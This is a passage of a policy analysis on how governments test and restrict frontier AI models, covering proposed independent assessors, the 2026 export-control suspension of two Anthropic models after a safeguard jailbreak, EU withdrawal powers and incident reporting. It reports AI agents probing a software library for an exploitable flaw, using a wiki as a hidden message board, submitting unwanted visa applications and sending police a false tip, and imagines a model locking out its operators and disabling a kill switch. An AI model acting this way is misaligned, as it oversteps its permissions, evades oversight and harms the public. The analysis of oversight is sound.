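Liu proposes putting federally funded research and development centres between the developers and the NSA. These are laboratories that a university or non-profit usually runs for a government agency under a long-term contract. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Defense Department would designate them as assessors, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. She bases the proposal on FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies approve cloud services. In that programme, outside assessors test a product before officials authorise it.

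The centres' main attraction is that they don't need developers' money. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't have to please clients such as OpenAI or Google. They also have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, which a new organisation might take years to acquire. Liu accepts that an extra assessor adds delay and expense but considers both manageable, because the centres already work under defence contracts.

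That is plausible for the buildings but less so for the people. Experts who can judge a frontier model's hacking ability are scarce, and any who worked on these assessments would have to leave other defence projects. Time is also short, because the government has a covered model for at most 30 days, whereas FedRAMP reviews have often taken months. If the assessor started only after the NSA had finished, one of them would have to rush.

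The assessor could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark instead of every model. Whenever the NSA changed the test, the assessor would look for broken tasks and an unreasonable threshold, and each year it would recheck a sample of past decisions. This would catch a systematic error, though perhaps not before the NSA had misjudged a few models.

The conflict of interest is harder to remove. All the centres Liu names work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that found the NSA's benchmark worthless would be criticising part of its main customer. It would be highly independent of developers but not very independent of the agency it was checking.

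A sponsor outside the Pentagon would help. The Energy Department has similar centres, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with people cleared to handle nuclear secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre under the Commerce Department, which could compete with industry for staff while staying free of commercial interests. Because it would depend on Commerce, it could criticise the NSA more comfortably than it could criticise CAISI. But the new centre doesn't exist yet, so the existing centres could start much sooner.

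### A clearinghouse for private evaluators

Private evaluators that charge for their work have a conflict of interest, because the developer they examine is also their customer. Many of them are small, and Tech Policy Press warns that this leaves them vulnerable to direct financial dependence on AI companies. An evaluator that earns its income equally from three clients would lose a third of it if one left, so it could feel pressure to please them even if none threatened to leave.

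In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh suggest a clearinghouse that would break the direct link between developers and evaluators. Developers that opted in would pay the clearinghouse, which would choose an accredited evaluator for each audit. The fees would also support new firms, so that the same few didn't get all the work. Siegel Singh, the only critic the Associated Press story on CAISSI quotes by name, had this proposal to promote when she called for nonpartisan experts.

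Pooling the money reduces each developer's influence but doesn't remove it. Under an opt-in scheme, a developer can always leave, and if six companies paid equal fees, one that left in anger would take a sixth of the budget with it. The clearinghouse would bear that loss instead of the evaluator, and might start to assign its more agreeable evaluators to its more nervous members.

A compulsory fee would solve this, and American accounting already has one. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit that sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and punishes bad firms. All publicly traded companies have to help pay for it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that this gives the board a virtually unlimited budget with little oversight, though supporters would describe much the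 same arrangement as independence.

Some members of the board's investor advisory group (MIAG, 2025) objected to a bill in Congress that would have abolished the board and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission without the money to pay for it. The board was still inspecting auditors in 2026. An AI clearinghouse would be newer and probably have fewer defenders.

When auditors are supervised, outsiders also have to interpret the supervisor's inspection results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) describes a remarkable improvement in the largest accounting firms' results between the 2024 and 2025 inspection cycles. This could reflect better audits or more lenient inspections. Outsiders would have the same doubt about a clearinghouse that reported fewer failures among its evaluators every year, so it would need to publish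 its inspection methods as well as the totals.

Writing the standards would be difficult too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An organization that helps write a test may also have ties to companies whose models will take it. Meta, for example, bought 49% of Scale the year before Scale published its chemistry benchmark with CAISSI. That doesn't make the benchmark bad, but an accreditation body would want an organization without such a shareholder to check it.

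The clearinghouse could shorten the delay by keeping a list of accredited teams that had already signed standard contracts, and assigning one at short notice. If it waited until a developer announced a model to look for an evaluator, the developer and evaluator would spend the weeks before launch arguing about confidentiality. The standard contracts could also settle the fifth question by letting the evaluator publish a short result that the developer couldn't veto. But specialists are scarce, and the next team on the list might know a lot about hacking and nothing about biological viruses.

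The proposal's largest weakness is its exposure to political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors under federal supervision partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the independence of government agencies. One of these, *Slaughter*, concerns the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, and a president who could dismiss its head could influence which evaluators were accredited and which got work. The evaluators would be safer than CAISSI's directors have been, since no president could dismiss them, but a hostile clearinghouse could stop sending them models.

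## What a government can do after a bad result

If testers find that a new model will guide an ordinary user through an attack on a hospital's network, they tell the developer. Government testers also tell their superiors. AISI and CAISI can't stop the release, so that decision falls to ministers or officials, whose powers differ greatly between the US, the UK and the EU.

### From advice to an order

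The mildest response is advice, which the developer may ignore. A government can also ask for a delay, as the Trump administration did when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers for twelve days.

Governments are also large customers. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, defence contractors had to verify that they didn't use the company's models in government work, according to CPO Magazine. That label followed a dispute over military uses of the models. An agency could set a similar condition after a bad test result, which would leave the model on sale to everyone else.

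A stronger option is to restrict the model under a law written for another purpose. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The authority was concerned about privacy and had not tested the model for dangerous abilities.

The strongest action a government can take is to order a model's withdrawal under a law written for AI. Of the three jurisdictions, only the European Union has a law that allows such an order.

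| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | CAISSI, under its agreements | AISI, under its agreements | AI Office |
| Request to delay | Yes, used in June 2026 | Possible, but not binding | Possible, but not binding |
| Contract condition | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each public buyer |
| Restriction under another law | Export controls, used in June 2026 | Data protection law, for example | Data protection law, for example |
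| Order to withdraw under an AI law | No | No | Yes, Article 93 |

Britain's experience with Huawei suggests how long it can take to add such a power. The board overseeing the tests of Huawei's equipment reported in 2018 that it could give only limited assurance. In 2021 Parliament passed a law letting ministers order phone companies to remove the equipment, and ministers used it in 2022. American sanctions on Huawei's chips did more to prompt the removal than the board's findings did. None of the British proposals of autumn 2026 would let ministers withdraw a model because of an AISI result.

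### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

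Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed their findings to the treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who also said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention such a request.

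At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so three days after the launch it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers.

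The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbroken Fable identified some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all succeeded, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other researchers could repeat the test on any of those models they had access to. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

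### The part played by government testing

Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. At a House hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), he denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was "based on our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, was responsible for the department's assessments.

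That answer doesn't establish that CAISI tested the jailbreak before the letter went out, or that it considered the model too dangerous to sell. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the only known finding by the government's testers supported the developer. CAISI hasn't published a report that could confirm it, and days before the letter, officials had reportedly told it to pause such reports.

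On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of everyone who had worked on them. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. A company would need these basic facts to contest a bad result, and the department hadn't made them public.

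So the known trigger was a report from another company. A government evaluation may have influenced the decision, but nobody has produced one that justified it.

### The disputed legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department has fairly regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler told the House that the letters don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licences do.

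Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the letter became public, thought the legal basis was at least plausible. The text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, made the department's position look weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the letter cites. One is a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country and didn't name a military intelligence use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

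Both provisions raise the same problem, which is that a customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer, but the model stays on the servers. For a foreigner inside the United States, export law applies only if the company "releases" technology to that person. Under the department's own 2016 rule, the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release. The department also treats cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

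The government's best reply is probably that a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. But as Harvard Law Review points out, a programmer can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export under the rules. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help build a cyber weapon. That might support restricting dangerous answers, but the letter restricted the whole model. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover ordinary chatbot access at all.

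Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that Congress must clearly authorise a policy of such importance, a principle the Supreme Court had relied on in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs. The department lifted the restriction a week later, which may leave the court with no live dispute to decide. Anthropic complied throughout. Breaking export law can bring criminal penalties, so few companies would challenge a doubtful order by ignoring it.

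### How the restriction ended

The government lifted the restriction in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that there were enough safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable was publicly available again the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the filter, so the government's evaluators had a clearer role in ending the restriction than in starting it.

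Anthropic also promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane's account of Lutnick's letter. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its engineers would work beside the testers, and it would provide computing power for government research.

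Lutnick's letter reserves the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. It doesn't define a breach or provide for a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane notes that the detailed terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping to them.

### Control over release without a licensing law

The United States has no licensing system for frontier models. Such a system would require every developer to apply before launch and would set a standard for approval. Transformer therefore overstated the legal position when it concluded in June that a developer now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. The clause against licensing in Executive Order 14409 didn't prevent the Commerce Department from acting, because the clause doesn't affect export law.

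But the government can influence a release without a licensing system. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's voluntary route. A company that hears this from the head of export controls will probably treat a request to delay a release as an instruction.

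This power is strongest against an American company that serves customers worldwide from its own computers and can't identify the foreigners among them. A developer that checked nationality could keep serving Americans, much as Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so they might not cover a model whose weights anyone can download. A court could still rule that remote access isn't an export.

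The government can therefore act at short notice to control model releases by the largest American developers, but it may not be able to defend that control in court.

### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's power is clearer. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the supply of a model in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. Withdrawing a product stops further supply, while recalling it also takes it back from customers who already have it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, either order could mean switching off European access.

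The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can order a withdrawal or recall without such a finding, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate. However, it would have trouble persuading a court that a recall met that standard if it hadn't tested the model.

Before acting, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's new filter and promises would fit this procedure well, and the Commission would have to set out the commitments in a formal decision. A developer that refuses a measure risks the same fines as one that refuses access to a model.

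Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned these powers on 11 September 2026, after a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier didn't threaten action against any particular model, and by 6 December the Commission had announced no measure under Article 93.

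The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing models. According to Cornelißen, it had access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. A bad result from its tests could give the Commission a reason to open its own evaluation, but ENISA has no power under Article 93.

The two systems have opposite weaknesses. The Commerce Department shut down two models three days after their launch, on uncertain legal grounds and with little explanation. The Commission has a firm legal basis and must give reasons, but by early December it had gone no further than sending written questions. It hasn't yet shown how quickly it would order interim measures in an urgent case.

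### Reporting incidents

A government needs to know about an incident before it can act. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have also promised to send an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

It is less clear which incidents count. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported an incident involving RubyGems, an online software library. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI agents targeted the library in May, and said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest. OpenAI had reported the more serious attack on Hugging Face,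 so Euractiv suspects that the company interprets its duty to report narrowly.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had reported it, but Euractiv writes that OpenAI had not.

On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair the damage and prevent a repeat, and called this "not optional". Anthropic had just told the government that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model hadn't hacked any of the department's systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. *Anthropic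 breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the task force's full statement.

The statement has much less legal force than its tone suggests. It doesn't cite a statute, define an incident or name a penalty. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, presumably the voluntary accord of 29 September. A company that stayed silent would therefore not break a federal reporting law, but it would risk losing government contracts or receiving another export letter. The leaders of the task force include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers.

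State laws are more specific but cover fewer kinds of incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so 20 unwanted visa applications probably wouldn't qualify. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

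The task force may propose something firmer. It adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days from then, until mid-February, to finish its work. Gold reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects.

### Bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had not made testing or approval of frontier models compulsory. The bill that comes closest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as weights and training data on request. A developer that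 released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The bill would require testing but would not require approval for release. A developer that cooperated fully and got a terrible result could still release the model, unless officials used another law to stop it. The Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include an approval requirement.

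The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representative Ted Lieu and others, would require companies to build a means of shutting down their AI systems after something goes wrong. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the idea. A switch would have helped Anthropic little in June, when it had both models offline within hours. It would be more useful against a model that had locked out its operators, unless the model had also disabled the switch.

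The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. The bill would not require tests, but it could strengthen the weakest part of the department's legal argument. Rozenshtein sees the House's vote as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover remote access.

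This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that hasn't passed both chambers by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Whether governments should be able to block a release

Anthropic opposed the June order but supports a government power to block unsafe models. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government be able to stop a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The argument for such a power is that the developer gains from the release, while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. It is strongest for downloadable models, because recalling them later would achieve very little.

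However, test results are sometimes wrong. In the invented example of 1,000 models, officials who blocked all 240 flagged models would wrongly block 80 of them, or a third, and would still let through 40 models with a severe problem. Blocking only models that also failed a second, independent test would reduce wrongful blocks but let more dangerous models through.

Officials can also make mistakes for political reasons. Hegseth, whose department was in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the June order. His reaction doesn't prove the order was retaliation, but that suspicion was hard to dismiss because the evidence was secret.

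Blocking a model also has security drawbacks. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt defenders who were using the models to protect networks, and helped Chinese competitors. Customers abroad learned that they could lose access to an American model on a Friday evening. If a Chinese model can do the same dangerous thing, as Kimi K2.7 could in Anthropic's test, blocking the American model doesn't remove the danger. The competition argument is weaker when the American model is well ahead, because a block then denies attackers an ability they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, but argue that the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition.

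Rasser proposes a new agency that would have options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. It would review models for up to 30 days before release, mostly while developers were running their own tests. A narrow jailbreak might lead to a repair and closer monitoring, while a moderate risk might lead to limited access. If a threat was reported to be acute, the agency would have 72 hours to check the report and could then impose a temporary order. It would have to publish unclassified findings, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

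The 72-hour limit is realistic only if the agency already knows the model well. In June, the agency would have had to repeat Amazon's method and try it on other models, which is feasible in three days. Deciding whether an unfamiliar model could help someone make a biological weapon would take much longer. Review before release could give the agency that familiarity, but developers now sometimes launch models three weeks apart, so a 30-day review could delay a release.

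It would also need far more people. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and cites an estimate of $84 million a year for a properly equipped centre, more than eight times CAISI's current budget. Without that money, officials with the legal power to block models would have to choose between approving models they hadn't properly tested and delaying safe ones until testers were available.
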